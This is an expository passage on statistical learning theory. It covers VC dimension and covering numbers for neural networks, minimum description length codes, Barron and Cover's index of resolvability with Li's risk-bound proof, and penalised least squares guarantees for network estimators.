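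At N given points, a step unit produces a string of N zeros and ones that shows which side of a hyperplane each point lies on. Different weights often produce the same string. With one input and all steps facing the same way, 20,000 distinct points allow only 20,001 strings. In higher dimensions, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension limits the number of strings. The VC dimension of a class of 0–1 functions is the largest D for which the class can produce all 2^D strings on some set of D points. In the plane, half-spaces can produce all eight strings on the corners of a triangle, but no four points allow all sixteen, so D = 3. For half-spaces in d dimensions, D = d + 1.

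A combinatorial lemma of Sauer, and of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, bounds the number of strings at N ≥ D points by (eN/D)^D. Putting N = 2n and D = d + 1 gives at most

(2en/(d + 1))^(d+1)

strings for one step unit. With ten inputs and 10,000 examples, the logarithm is 11 × log(4,942), or 94 nats, while d log n is 92. This count covers both the direction and the threshold of the unit, with no need to choose a precision. Two different strings differ at one or more of the 2n points, so the sample itself determines the finest distinction that matters.

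The exponent d + 1 is slightly too large because, as *Shallow Packings* points out, half-spaces select only on the order of N^d subsets of N points. For points in general position, the exact number of strings is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients (N − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to d. In the example, the logarithm of this number is 85 nats, which the standard bound overstates by about a tenth.

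For a network of m step units, the bound on the internal parameters becomes (2en/(d + 1))^((d+1)m). The outer weights still take real values, so they need their own cover. Cheang and Barron use a result of David Haussler on packings, which are sets of functions that all lie more than a given distance apart. A packing that cannot be extended is also a cover, because every function in the class lies within that distance of one of its members. With a precision ε of order 1/n in root mean square distance, the outer weights contribute a factor of about (en²/2)^m, apart from a small factor of order m. The n is squared because, in the version of Haussler's bound that Baxter and Bartlett give for VC classes, the exponent of 1/ε is proportional to p for the L_p distance, and root mean square distance has p = 2.

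Describing each unit thus takes 94 nats for its hyperplane and 19 for its outer weight. Five units take about 563 nats, and Cheang and Barron add a few more for the choice of m. The precision here must be of order 1/n because the condition on their penalty includes a term proportional to n times the precision, as in the linear case above.

Barron's estimator chooses a function from a parameter grid that a statistician can fix before seeing any data. The statistician cannot construct the cover at the 2n points, because half of those points belong to a sample that is never drawn. Cheang and Barron's estimator instead searches over all step networks of size m, and only the bound on the size of the cover enters the penalty. However, the internal weights of these networks need no bound, because multiplying a and b by the same positive number leaves the half-space unchanged.

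A sup-norm cover is also a cover on any sample and under any input distribution, so it is stronger than a cover on the observed points alone. For units with bounded slope, using one adds little to the description length. Step units have no finite sup-norm cover, so it is natural to count the distinct patterns they produce on the observed points instead.

### Parameter count is not description length

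For the networks above, the log-cardinality is roughly the number of parameters times log n. This rule depends on the range of the parameters and on how the function varies with them. Mao and Xu illustrate the first condition with a one-dimensional interval that has larger metric entropy than a three-dimensional cube. At precision 0.05, the interval from 0 to 1,000,000 needs ten million points, or 16 nats, while the unit cube needs 1,000 points, or 7 nats.

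The second condition can fail even more severely. The functions of one variable that equal 1 where sin(wx) is positive and 0 elsewhere have a single parameter w, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because at suitable points some large w produces any desired string of zeros and ones. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a neural network example in which Maiorov and Pinkus constructed a smooth, increasing sigmoid with which networks of two hidden layers and fixed width can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. These networks have a fixed number of parameters, but the class has no finite sup-norm cover at small ε.

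A known bound on the weights excludes such cases for ordinary sigmoids, but a statistician may not know a suitable bound in advance. Barron instead puts a prior density on all parameter vectors and uses minus the logarithm of each grid cell's prior probability as its codelength. Large weights then have longer descriptions. Under the standard Cauchy density, 1/(π(1 + w²)), a weight of 100 adds 10.4 nats to the codelength, on top of the nats needed for its precision. Under the standard normal density it adds about 5,000. When the internal weights have to grow with the network, densities with polynomial tails, like the Cauchy, keep the total codelength at order m d log n. A standard normal prior doesn't, but a normal prior whose variance for the internal weights is proportional to τ² does, apart from a term of order C².

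For ReLU units, a bound on the slope of the whole function can also replace the bound on the weights. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) first merges units whose kinks lie on the same hyperplane, since these can have huge weights that cancel. At a typical point on one of the remaining hyperplanes, all the other units are locally linear, so the jump in slope equals the coefficient of a single unit. If the slope of the function never exceeds L, that jump is at most 2L, so every coefficient is at most 2L in absolute value, however large the original weights were. For fixed L, the resulting cover has log-cardinality of order m d log(md/ε). The argument relies on kinks, so it does not carry over directly to smooth activation functions.

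In deep networks the range of the weights can matter more than the desired precision. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*, consider networks with L layers, width W and weights of size at most B. They show that the metric entropy is within constant factors of

W²L · log((W + 1)^L B^L / ε)

when W and L are both at least 60. The number of weights is of order W²L, and the logarithm is the cost of each. With L = 60, W = 100 and B = 1, the term L log(W + 1) is 277 nats, whereas a precision of 1/10,000 contributes 9. The reason is that a rounding error in an early layer can grow as it passes through the later ones. A network with one hidden layer avoids this growth, since its rounding error of 4vCε does not depend on the width. The matching lower bound, however, covers only deep networks, so it does not settle whether m d log n is the smallest possible cost for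 a single hidden layer.

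## Why a short description guarantees low risk

### Two-part codes and redundancy

A short description of a network is useful in estimation because it can form the first part of a code for the data. Suppose a sender transmits the responses Y_1, …, Y_n to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a candidate function f, which takes L(f) nats, and then describes the responses using the probabilities that f assigns to them. If p_f(y | x) is the density of a response y at input x according to f, the second part takes

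Σ_{i=1}^{n} log(1/p_f(Y_i | X_i))

nats. (The sender must also round continuous responses, but this costs the same number of nats for every f.) The total length of this two-part code is small when f both predicts the responses well and has a short description.

A sender who knew the target f* could omit the first part and encode the data with the true density p_{f*}. No code has a smaller expected length, so the length of this code is the ideal codelength. The redundancy of any other code is its excess length over this ideal.

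Using f in place of f* adds, on average,

D(f*, f) = E log(p_{f*}(Y | X) / p_f(Y | X))

nats per example. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the two densities agree. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², the logarithm is ((Y − f(X))² − (Y − f*(X))²)/(2σ²). The expected difference between these two squared errors is ‖f − f*‖², so D(f*, f) = ‖f − f*‖²/(2σ²).

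Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, combined the two costs in the index of resolvability,

R_n(f*) = min_f { D(f*, f) + L(f)/n },

where the minimum runs over a countable list of candidates. (The paper's introduction misprints the formula, and Barron and Cover (1991), in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"*, restore this version.)

The index bounds the expected redundancy per example. For any candidate f, the shortest two-part description of the data is no longer than the one that uses f, whose expected redundancy is nD(f*, f) + L(f). Choosing the f that minimises this sum and dividing by n gives the bound R_n(f*).

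As an example, let the target be the constant 0.3, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The candidates are constants between 0 and 1, arranged in levels. Level k contains the midpoints of 2^k equal subintervals. Describing a candidate at level k takes k + 1 bits for the level and k bits for the subinterval, so its codelength is (2k + 1) log 2 nats. The 2^k candidates at level k together contribute 2^(−(k+1)) to the Kraft sum, and these contributions add up to 1 over all levels.

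| Examples n | Best candidate | D(f*, f) | L(f)/n | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0200 | 0.0693 | 0.0893 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0013 | 0.0208 | 0.0220 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.0013 | 0.0021 | 0.0033 |
| 10,000 | 0.3125 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |

With ten examples the best candidate is 0.5, because any closer value would need more extra nats to describe than it would save in describing the responses. Barron and colleagues note that an approximation can also be the best candidate when the target itself is in the list, if the target's codelength is large for the sample size.

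### The risk bound

A proof relating redundancy, which concerns code length, to risk, which concerns the distance between the estimate f̂ and the target, must account for f̂ having been chosen to suit the particular sample. Barron and Cover proved that the index governs the rate at which such estimates converge. The finite-sample version below comes from Jonathan Li's 1999 thesis, and Barron and colleagues give its short proof.

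The proof measures distance with the affinity between two densities,

A(f) = E √(p_f(Y | X) / p_{f*}(Y | X)),

where the expectation is over one new example from the true distribution. It equals the integral of √(p_f p_{f*}), so it is 1 if the densities agree and 0 if they never overlap. The loss is the Bhattacharyya divergence,

d(f*, f) = −2 log A(f).

Let ρ(f) be the likelihood ratio of f on the whole sample, the product of p_f(Y_i | X_i)/p_{f*}(Y_i | X_i) over the n examples. If f is fixed in advance, √ρ(f) has expectation A(f)^n. By Markov's inequality, the probability that ρ(f) ≥ 1, meaning that f fits the sample at least as well as the target f*, is at most A(f)^n. For example, if f and f* are constants that differ by 0.5 and the noise has variance 1, then A(f) is 0.969 and the bound for 100 examples is 0.044.

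One candidate at this distance has probability at most 0.044 of beating the target. With 1,000 such candidates, the bounds add up to 44, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Now suppose that each candidate has codelength log 1,000 and the criterion includes twice the codelength. A wrong candidate then has to achieve √ρ(f) ≥ 1,000 to beat an unpenalised target. This divides each probability bound by 1,000, so they sum to 0.044. The Kraft inequality extends this argument to lists of any length with unequal codelengths.

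The theorem is as follows. Let the candidates form a countable list, with codelengths that satisfy Σ_f exp(−L(f)) ≤ 1, and let f̂ minimise

Σ_{i=1}^{n} log(1/p_f(Y_i | X_i)) + 2L(f).

Then for every target f* and every sample size n,

E d(f*, f̂) ≤ min_f { D(f*, f) + 2L(f)/n }.

The right-hand side is the index of resolvability with 2L in place of L.

### Li's proof

The proof starts from an identity:

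n d(f*, f̂) = 2 log[ √ρ(f̂) exp(−L(f̂)) / A(f̂)^n ] + { log(1/ρ(f̂)) + 2L(f̂) }.

If we expand the first logarithm, everything on the right cancels except −2n log A(f̂), which is the left-hand side. The quantity in braces is the redundancy of the code that describes f̂ in 2L(f̂) nats. We still have to show that the first term has expectation at most zero.

That term is difficult to handle directly because f̂ and ρ depend on the same data. But f̂ is in the list, and the ratio in square brackets is positive for every candidate, so its value at f̂ is at most the sum over all candidates,

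S = Σ_f √ρ(f) exp(−L(f)) / A(f)^n.

The proof uses the countable list at this step. The sum no longer involves the selected function, so every term concerns a candidate fixed in advance. Later work extends the theorem to uncountable classes.

The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives E log S ≤ log E S. The expectation of √ρ(f) is A(f)^n, because the data come from f* and the examples are independent. Each affinity therefore cancels with its denominator, leaving

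E S = Σ_f exp(−L(f)).

The cancellation also requires that L(f) not depend on the data, since otherwise exp(−L(f)) would stay inside the expectation. The Kraft inequality bounds the sum by 1, so its logarithm is at most zero.

Thus the expected value of n d(f*, f̂) is at most the expected redundancy of f̂. Since f̂ minimises the criterion, its redundancy is at most that of any fixed f, whose expected redundancy is nD(f*, f) + 2L(f). Choosing the f that minimises this expectation and dividing by n completes the proof.

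The argument does not require the target to be in the list or the densities to be bounded. It also allows the Kraft inequality to fail by a moderate amount. *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties* (Brinda and Klusowski, 2017) shows that a Kraft sum of z adds 2 log z / n to the bound. With 10,000 examples, even z = 1,000 adds only 0.0014. If the sum is infinite, this form of the bound gives no guarantee.

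If N candidates each have codelength log N, they all receive the same penalty, so f̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate. If the candidates form a cover such that some candidate f has D(f*, f) ≤ ε², the risk is at most ε² + 2 log N / n. The log-cardinality of a cover therefore appears directly in the risk bound, provided that the cover controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

When the inputs are random, neither the list nor the codelengths may depend on the observed inputs, as Kawakita and Takeuchi (2016) stress in *Minimum Description Length Principle in Supervised Learning with Application to Lasso*. The affinity is an average over inputs, so it would not cancel against a codelength that varies with them. If the inputs are fixed, the affinity refers to those same inputs, and the list and codelengths may depend on them. Barron's parameter grid does not depend on the observed inputs, but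 the cover of step networks at 2n sample points does, so Cheang and Barron need a different proof for that case.

Kawakita and Takeuchi also point out that this condition may loosen the bound, because a fixed code has to work for all inputs and can be longer than one that adapts to them.

The same proof limits how far the loss can exceed the redundancy on a single sample. Their difference is at most 2 log S, and S has expectation at most 1. By Markov's inequality,

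P( n d(f*, f̂) − redundancy ≥ τ ) ≤ P( S ≥ exp(τ/2) ) ≤ exp(−τ/2).

The difference is therefore stochastically smaller than an exponential random variable of mean 2, meaning that it is no more likely than that variable to exceed any given level. The probability that it exceeds 9.2 nats, which is 0.0009 nats per example with 10,000 examples, is at most 1 per cent. The redundancy also varies between samples. For Gaussian noise and fixed inputs, the log-likelihood part of a given candidate's redundancy has a variance equal to twice its mean, so if the mean is 50 nats, the standard deviation is 10 nats.

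### Why the loss is not Kullback–Leibler divergence

The theorem has d on the left and D on the right. They are related by

H² ≤ d ≤ D,

where H² = 2(1 − A) is the squared Hellinger distance, the integral of (√p_f − √p_{f*})². The second inequality is Jensen's inequality again. A bound on the expected value of D(f*, f̂) would therefore be stronger, but it cannot hold in general.

Suppose the responses are uniform on [0, 2], and the list contains this density and the uniform density on [0, 1], with equal codelengths. With probability 2^(−n), all n responses fall below 1, and the estimator chooses the wrong density. That density assigns probability zero to half of the possible responses, so its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is infinite. The expected divergence is therefore infinite for every n, even though the mistake happens in only about one in a million samples when n = 20.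 The affinity between the two densities is 1/√2, so the loss d from this mistake is only log 2, or about 0.69. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, gives the same reason for using divergences that are always well defined.

This problem cannot occur if the log-density ratios are bounded. If |log(p_{f*}/p_f)| ≤ B for every candidate f and every possible observation, then D(f*, f) ≤ (2 + B) d(f*, f). Barron and colleagues conclude that the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most 2 + B times the bound in the theorem. In binary classification, if the target and all candidates give class 1 a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, then B = log 9 and 2 + B is at most 4.2.

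### Gaussian noise and squared error

Gaussian noise has unbounded log-density ratios, because they are linear in the response. A direct calculation is possible instead. Under the model Y = f(X) + noise of variance σ²,

log(1/p_f(Y | X)) = (Y − f(X))²/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²).

The last term is the same for every f. Dropping it and multiplying the criterion by 2σ²/n gives

(1/n) Σ_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i − f(X_i))² + 4σ²L(f)/n.

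This is penalised least squares with pen(f) = 4σ²L(f). The factor σ² converts nats into the units of squared error.

The affinity also has a simple form. At a fixed input, let Δ = f(x) − f*(x). The product of the square roots of the two Gaussian densities is a Gaussian density centred midway between the means, multiplied by exp(−Δ²/(8σ²)). The affinity is therefore exp(−Δ²/(8σ²)), and the loss is

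d = Δ²/(4σ²),

or Δ²/4 for unit variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is Δ²/(2σ²), exactly twice as large. Castro (2013), in *Lectures 12 and 13*, uses these formulas to obtain a bound for fixed inputs. Writing ‖·‖_n² for the average squared difference over the n inputs, it is

E‖f̂ − f*‖_n² ≤ 2 min_f { ‖f − f*‖_n² + 4σ²L(f)/n }.

The factor 2 outside the minimum is the ratio of D to d. Because it exceeds 1, the bound does not guarantee convergence to the closest candidate when the target is outside the list. Brinda and Klusowski cite examples in which an estimator with the doubled penalty never converges to that candidate.

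With random inputs the affinity is an average of exp(−Δ(X)²/(8σ²)) over the input distribution, and d is no longer exactly proportional to squared error. Suppose that f* and all candidates take values in an interval of length b, so that Δ² ≤ b². Let t = Δ(X)²/(8σ²), which is then at most T = b²/(8σ²). Since −log A ≥ 1 − A,

d(f*, f) ≥ 2 E(1 − exp(−t)).

The function 1 − exp(−t) is concave, so on [0, T] it lies above the straight line joining its endpoints: 1 − exp(−t) ≥ t(1 − exp(−T))/T. Substituting this gives

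‖f − f*‖² ≤ 4σ²K d(f*, f), with K = T/(1 − exp(−T)).

The theorem then becomes

E‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ 2K min_f { ‖f − f*‖² + 4σ²L(f)/n }.

The constant 2K is 2.1 when b = σ, 2.5 when b = 2σ, 4.6 when b = 4σ and 25 when b = 10σ. It is always at most 2 + b²/(4σ²). As σ decreases with b fixed, the constant grows but the penalty shrinks, and their product is at most (8σ² + b²)L(f)/n. The constant also multiplies the approximation error, which does not shrink with σ.

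When the inputs are random, some limit on the functions' values is necessary. A candidate might equal the target except on a region with probability 0.001. A sample of 1,000 inputs misses this region with probability 0.37, and the data then contain no evidence against the candidate. Its affinity with the target is at least 0.999 however much the two differ on the region, but its squared distance from the target can be arbitrarily large. If the statistician knows an interval that contains the values of f*, clipping every candidate to that interval solves the problem without lengthening any description.

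Consider the five-unit networks in the earlier grid, which have ten inputs and 441 nats each. If σ = b = 1 and the networks are clipped to the known interval, the penalty term with 10,000 examples is 4 × 441/10,000 = 0.18, and multiplying by 2K gives 0.38. The bound is then valid but uninformative, because the constant function at the middle of the interval never has a squared error above 0.25. With 100,000 examples and the same grid, the penalty contributes 0.038, and the bound is useful if the grid contains a good approximation.

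The calculation assumes Gaussian noise throughout, since it treats squared error as a negative log-likelihood; other noise distributions need a separate argument.

### Why the penalty is twice the codelength

The factor 2 in the penalty comes from taking the square root of the likelihood ratio. Any power 1/α with α > 1 would also work, with a penalty of αL(f) and the loss

−α log E[ (p_f(Y | X)/p_{f*}(Y | X))^(1/α) ].

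This is a Rényi divergence of order 1 − 1/α. *Risk Bounds on MDL Estimators for Linear Regression Models* (Takeishi and Takeuchi, 2024) states the theorem in this form for regression with random inputs.

For Gaussian noise and fixed inputs, the loss is (1 − 1/α)Δ²/(2σ²), and the guarantee becomes

E‖f̂ − f*‖_n² ≤ (α/(α − 1)) min_f { ‖f − f*‖_n² + 2ασ²L(f)/n }.

Multiplying out gives the coefficients of the two errors:

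| α | Coefficient of approximation error | Coefficient of σ²L(f)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 22.2 |

Doubling the codelength (α = 2) gives the smallest coefficient on the description length, but a larger α is preferable if the approximation error dominates. The table also shows the effect of misestimating the noise variance. Using s² in place of σ² in the penalty 4σ²L(f) is equivalent to setting α = 2s²/σ², so the guarantee still holds, with different constants, as long as s² is more than half the true variance.

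As α approaches 1, the bound on squared error becomes infinite. At α = 1 the proof would use the likelihood ratio itself, whose expectation is 1 for any density p_f that is zero wherever p_{f*} is. The logarithm of that expectation is zero, so the loss would be the same for all such candidates.

An example from Zhang shows that the failure is real, not just a weakness of the proof. The true distribution is uniform on 2m points, where m is much larger than n. The list contains this distribution, with codelength log 4, and 2^n false ones. Each false distribution is uniform on a random half of the points and has codelength n log 2 + log(4/3). A false distribution whose half contains all n observations describes the data in n log 2 fewer nats than the true one. This exactly offsets the n log 2 in its codelength, so its total codelength is shorter than the true distribution's by log 4 − log(4/3)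 = log 3, or about 1.1 nats.

Each false distribution has a chance of about 2^(−n) of containing all the observations, and there are 2^n of them. Zhang shows that the estimator with the undoubled penalty selects a false one with probability at least 0.39, no matter how large n is. The index of resolvability is at most (log 4)/n, so it tends to zero, but the selected false distribution is at distance d = log 2 from the truth. Doubling the codelengths adds n log 2 nats, up to an additive constant, to the penalty on each false distribution relative to the true one. The estimator then selects the true distribution on every sample once n is at least 4.

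The ordinary codelength can still work if it leaves some slack in the Kraft inequality. For a list that does not change with n, Zhang proves a bound of the order of the index plus a term of order 1/n, provided that Σ_f exp(−sL(f)) is finite for some s < 1. Kawakita and Takeuchi similarly treat the whole doubled penalty as a codelength L and require it to satisfy a stronger Kraft inequality, with exp(−L/2) in place of exp(−L). On this view, the estimator still minimises the length of a valid two-part code, but its descriptions of the functions are longer than necessary.

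### Mixture and predictive codes

A mixture code avoids the doubling by averaging over the candidates instead of selecting one. It gives f the weight w(f) = exp(−L(f)) and codes the responses with the density Σ_f w(f) Π_i p_f(Y_i | X_i). This sum is at least as large as its largest term, so the mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with codelength L, and its expected redundancy is at most nR_n(f*). A predictive code describes the responses one at a time, each with a density based on the earlier examples. If that density is the Bayes prediction from the same weights, the predictive code has the same total length as the mixture code. By the chain rule, their expected redundancy is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler risks of the successive predictions, so the average of these risks over sample sizes 0 to n − 1 is at most R_n(f*), with the stronger loss and no factor 2. But this does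 not bound the risk at each sample size, and each prediction averages over the whole list instead of using a single fitted network. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, show that mixture, predictive and normalised maximum likelihood codes all attain the optimal codelength, known as stochastic complexity, up to terms that vanish asymptotically. Predictive codes can also use deep networks without describing their weights. Barron and colleagues recommend mixtures where the computation is feasible, but they analyse penalised likelihood because it is familiar and comparatively easy to compute.

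## From codelengths to a least squares guarantee

Li's proof requires the responses to follow the density used in the code, so the squared-error bound derived from it covers only Gaussian noise. If the responses are class labels 0 and 1, or the noise distribution is unknown, squared error is still a sensible measure of fit, but the affinities in the proof no longer cancel. Theorems for other kinds of noise therefore directly bound the gap between training error and expected error on new data.

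### Excess loss and its variance

The excess loss of a candidate f on one example is its squared error minus that of the target,

U_f = (Y − f(X))² − (Y − f*(X))².

Write W = Y − f*(X) for the noise and Δ = f(X) − f*(X). Expanding the squares gives

U_f = Δ² − 2WΔ.

The noise has mean zero at every input, so the expected excess loss of f is ‖f − f*‖². Let U_n(f) be the average excess loss over the n training examples. It differs from the training error of f by an amount that doesn't depend on f, so the penalised least squares estimate f̂ also minimises U_n(f) + pen(f)/n.

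Suppose the penalty is large enough that, for some constant C,

E max_f { ‖f − f*‖² − C[U_n(f) + pen(f)/n] } ≤ 0.

The maximum includes f̂, so the risk is at most C times the expectation of U_n(f̂) + pen(f̂)/n. Since f̂ minimises this quantity, we can replace it by any fixed f, for which U_n(f) has expectation ‖f − f*‖². This gives

E‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ C min_f { ‖f − f*‖² + pen(f)/n }.

A fit within A of the minimum adds at most CA to the bound. We still need to find how large the penalty must be.

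The answer depends on how much U_n(f) fluctuates. Suppose that the responses and all candidates take values in an interval of length b. Because the noise has mean zero given the input, Δ² and WΔ are uncorrelated, and so

Var(U_f) ≤ 4E[W²Δ²] + E[Δ⁴].

A variable confined to an interval of length b has variance at most b²/4, so the first term is at most b²‖f − f*‖². The second has the same bound because Δ² ≤ b². Therefore

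Var(U_f) ≤ 2b²‖f − f*‖².

The variance of the excess loss is thus at most a constant times its mean, so the penalty can be of order L/n for a codelength of L nats. Among e^L candidates whose excess losses have variance v, the largest fluctuation of U_n is typically around √(2vL/n). A candidate at squared distance r from the target can appear better than the target only if its fluctuation exceeds r. With v = 2b²r, this requires r ≤ √(4b²rL/n), or r ≤ 4b²L/n. If v did not shrink with r, the same reasoning would give only r ≤ √(2vL/n).

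### Barron's theorem for bounded responses

Barron proved the first of these guarantees in 1990 and restated it in the 1994 paper. The responses lie in a known interval of length b, and the statistician clips every candidate to that interval. The candidates form a countable list with codelengths L(f) that satisfy the Kraft inequality. The penalty is λL(f), where λ > 5b²/3. The risk is then at most

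γ min_f { ‖f − f*‖² + λL(f)/n }, with γ = (3λ + b²)/(3λ − 5b²).

Barron gives γ = 7 for λ = 2b² and γ = 2.5 for λ = 3b².

Nowak (2009), in *Lecture 12*, presents a derivation that he credits to Barron. It uses the Craig–Bernstein inequality, which bounds the fluctuations of an average in terms of its variance. For one candidate fixed in advance and any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

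‖f − f*‖² − U_n(f) ≤ λt/n + Var(U_f)/(2(λ − h)).

Here h = 2b²/3, which is a third of the largest possible deviation of U_f from its mean. By the variance bound above, the last term is at most α‖f − f*‖², where α = 3b²/(3λ − 2b²).

Now set t = L(f) + log(1/δ), a different value for each candidate. The inequality then fails for candidate f with probability at most δ exp(−L(f)), and by the Kraft inequality these probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

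(1 − α)‖f − f*‖² ≤ U_n(f) + λ(L(f) + log(1/δ))/n.

α is less than 1 exactly when λ > 5b²/3. Apart from the term in δ, the right-hand side is the criterion that f̂ minimises, so its value at f̂ is no larger than at any fixed f. Applying the Craig–Bernstein inequality again, in the other direction, bounds U_n(f) for that fixed f by (1 + α)‖f − f*‖² plus another term of order 1/n. The ratio (1 + α)/(1 − α) is γ. Nowak uses 5b² instead of 2b² in the variance bound, and so needs λ > 19b²/6.

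The second step is unnecessary for a bound on the risk, because U_n(f) has expectation exactly ‖f − f*‖² when f is fixed. Bernstein's bound on exponential moments gives, for every candidate,

E exp( n[(1 − α)‖f − f*‖² − U_n(f)]/λ ) ≤ 1.

The Jensen and Kraft steps from Li's proof then establish the condition on the maximum, with C = 1/(1 − α) = (3λ − 2b²)/(3λ − 5b²). This constant is smaller than γ, and there is no additional term of order 1/n.

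| λ | γ | C | Coefficient of L(f)/n in the risk bound, Cλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2b² | 7 | 4 | 8b² |
| 3b² | 2.5 | 1.75 | 5.25b² |
| 5b² | 1.6 | 1.3 | 6.5b² |
| 10b² | 1.24 | 1.12 | 11.2b² |
| 30b² | 1.07 | 1.04 | 31b² |

Of these values, λ = 3b² gives the smallest coefficient on the codelength, and a larger λ is better only when approximation error dominates.

The minimum description length principle with a Gaussian noise model suggests the smaller value λ = 2σ², which gives the ordinary, undoubled codelength. Barron notes that nobody had proved the theorem for this value with non-Gaussian noise. The variance of bounded responses is at most b²/4, so 2σ² is at most b²/2, less than a third of the threshold 5b²/3. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent, because it multiplies their exponential moments. Modha and Masry (1996), in *Minimum complexity regression estimation with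 weakly dependent observations*, extend Barron's framework to sequences in which only observations close together in time depend on each other.

### The square-root penalty of structural risk minimisation

Cheang and Barron say they improve on the square-root penalty of Vapnik's structural risk minimisation by making fuller use of the properties of squared error. The square root can be derived from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of the loss but not its variance. If b = 1, each squared error lies between 0 and 1, and the probability that the average over n examples falls short of its expectation by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to exp(−L) gives t = √(L/(2n)). Nowak shows that the resulting bound on excess risk is the approximation error plus a term of this order, and never falls below 1/√n.

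The 1/√n rate is too pessimistic for squared error, even when estimating a single constant. The mean of n responses with variance 1 has expected squared error 1/n, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 examples, whereas 1/√n is 0.01. But Nowak notes that 1/√n is the best possible rate in general for absolute error and for the 0–1 loss of classification. Under 0–1 loss, two classifiers that disagree often can have almost equal error rates, so the difference between their losses can have a large variance and a small mean.

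The Hoeffding bound has better constants. The table compares its leading term with 5.25L/n, the penalty part of the squared-error bound, for b = 1 and networks with five units and ten inputs, which have a codelength of 441 nats.

| Examples n | Hoeffding, √(L/(2n)) | Squared-error bound, 5.25L/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.148 | 0.232 |
| 100,000 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.0023 |

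The square-root penalty gives the smaller bound until n reaches about 55 times the codelength, or 24,000 examples in this case. Beyond that, its disadvantage grows in proportion to √n. The square-root penalty's bound has a coefficient of 1 on the approximation error instead of 1.75, which helps if no network in the list is close to the target.

### Step units and targets outside the model

Barron's estimator searches a grid of weights. McCaffrey and Gallant soon found by a continuity argument that least squares can search a bounded continuum of weights instead. The second theorem, due to Cheang and Barron, needs only the cover at 2n sample points. It requires neither a grid nor a bounded slope, so it also applies to step units.

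Let 𝒞 be a closed convex class of functions that contains the networks of every size, and let f_𝒞 be the function in 𝒞 closest to the target. If |Y| ≤ B₀ and every function in 𝒞 is at most B in absolute value, define B̄ = 2(B₀ + B). For step networks whose outer weights have total absolute value at most c, a sufficient penalty is

pen(m) = B̄² [ (d + 1)m log(2en/(d + 1)) + m log(en²/2) + log(m + 1) + 4 + log(1/q(m)) ],

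where the q(m) are prior probabilities for the network sizes, such as 6/(π²m²). The first two terms are the logarithms of the covering counts for the hyperplanes and the outer weights. For n ≥ 8, the theorem gives

E‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ ‖f_𝒞 − f*‖² + 4R_n + 4B̄²/n, where R_n = min_m { a_m² + pen(m)/n }.

Here the approximation error a_m² is the expected difference between the training error of f̂_m, the least squares fit with m units, and the smallest training error of any function in 𝒞. For these networks it is at most 4c²/m. The fit need not be an exact minimiser, as long as its training error is within 4c²/m of the smallest in 𝒞.

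If the responses and functions lie between −1/2 and 1/2, then B̄² = 4. With ten inputs, five units and 10,000 examples, the bracket is about 570 nats. The penalty per example is then 0.23 and contributes 0.91 to the bound, which is more than the 0.25 that a constant function guarantees. With a million examples, the contribution falls to 0.014.

A target can lie outside 𝒞, for example when its variation exceeds c. Suppose its squared distance from 𝒞 is 0.1. A risk bound with a leading constant of 2.5 then approaches 0.25 as n grows, while Cheang and Barron's bound approaches 0.1.

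Increasing λ in Barron's theorem moves γ towards 1, but this makes the penalty larger. For a fixed approximation error A and large λ, the bound exceeds A by about

2b²A/λ + λL/n.

The best λ is b√(2An/L), which gives an excess of 2b√(2AL/n). This is again of order √(L/n), so the advantage over structural risk minimisation disappears when the target is at a fixed distance from the model.

Cheang and Barron avoid this loss by using convexity. The excess loss of f relative to f_𝒞 is

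(Y − f(X))² − (Y − f_𝒞(X))² = (f(X) − f_𝒞(X))(f(X) + f_𝒞(X) − 2Y).

The last factor is at most B̄ in absolute value, so the variance is at most B̄²‖f − f_𝒞‖². In a convex class, the line from f_𝒞 to any other member f makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from f_𝒞 to the target. The generalised Pythagorean inequality then gives

‖f − f_𝒞‖² ≤ ‖f − f*‖² − ‖f_𝒞 − f*‖².

The right-hand side is the mean of this excess loss, so once again the variance is at most a constant times the mean.

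Networks of exactly m units do not form a convex class, since the average of two of them can have 2m different units. A class of two constant functions, −1 and 1, shows how nonconvexity can increase the error of least squares. Suppose every response is −1 or 1 and the mean response μ is small and positive. Least squares chooses the constant with the same sign as the average response, and a wrong choice increases the expected squared error by 4μ. When μ is about 0.75/√n, the wrong choice has probability about 0.23, so the expected excess is about 0.68/√n. If all constants between −1 and 1 are available, least squares chooses the average response itself, and the expected excess is at most 1/n. For 10,000 examples, the expected excess is about 0.0068 with two constants and at most 0.0001 with the whole interval.

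Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998) stated a general version of this contrast in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*. The number of examples needed grows at least as the inverse square of the required accuracy for non-convex classes, but only as the inverse, up to logarithmic factors, for convex classes with finite pseudo-dimension (an extension of the VC dimension to real-valued functions). They conclude that fitting the convex hull of a class instead of the class itself improves the approximation without requiring many more examples.

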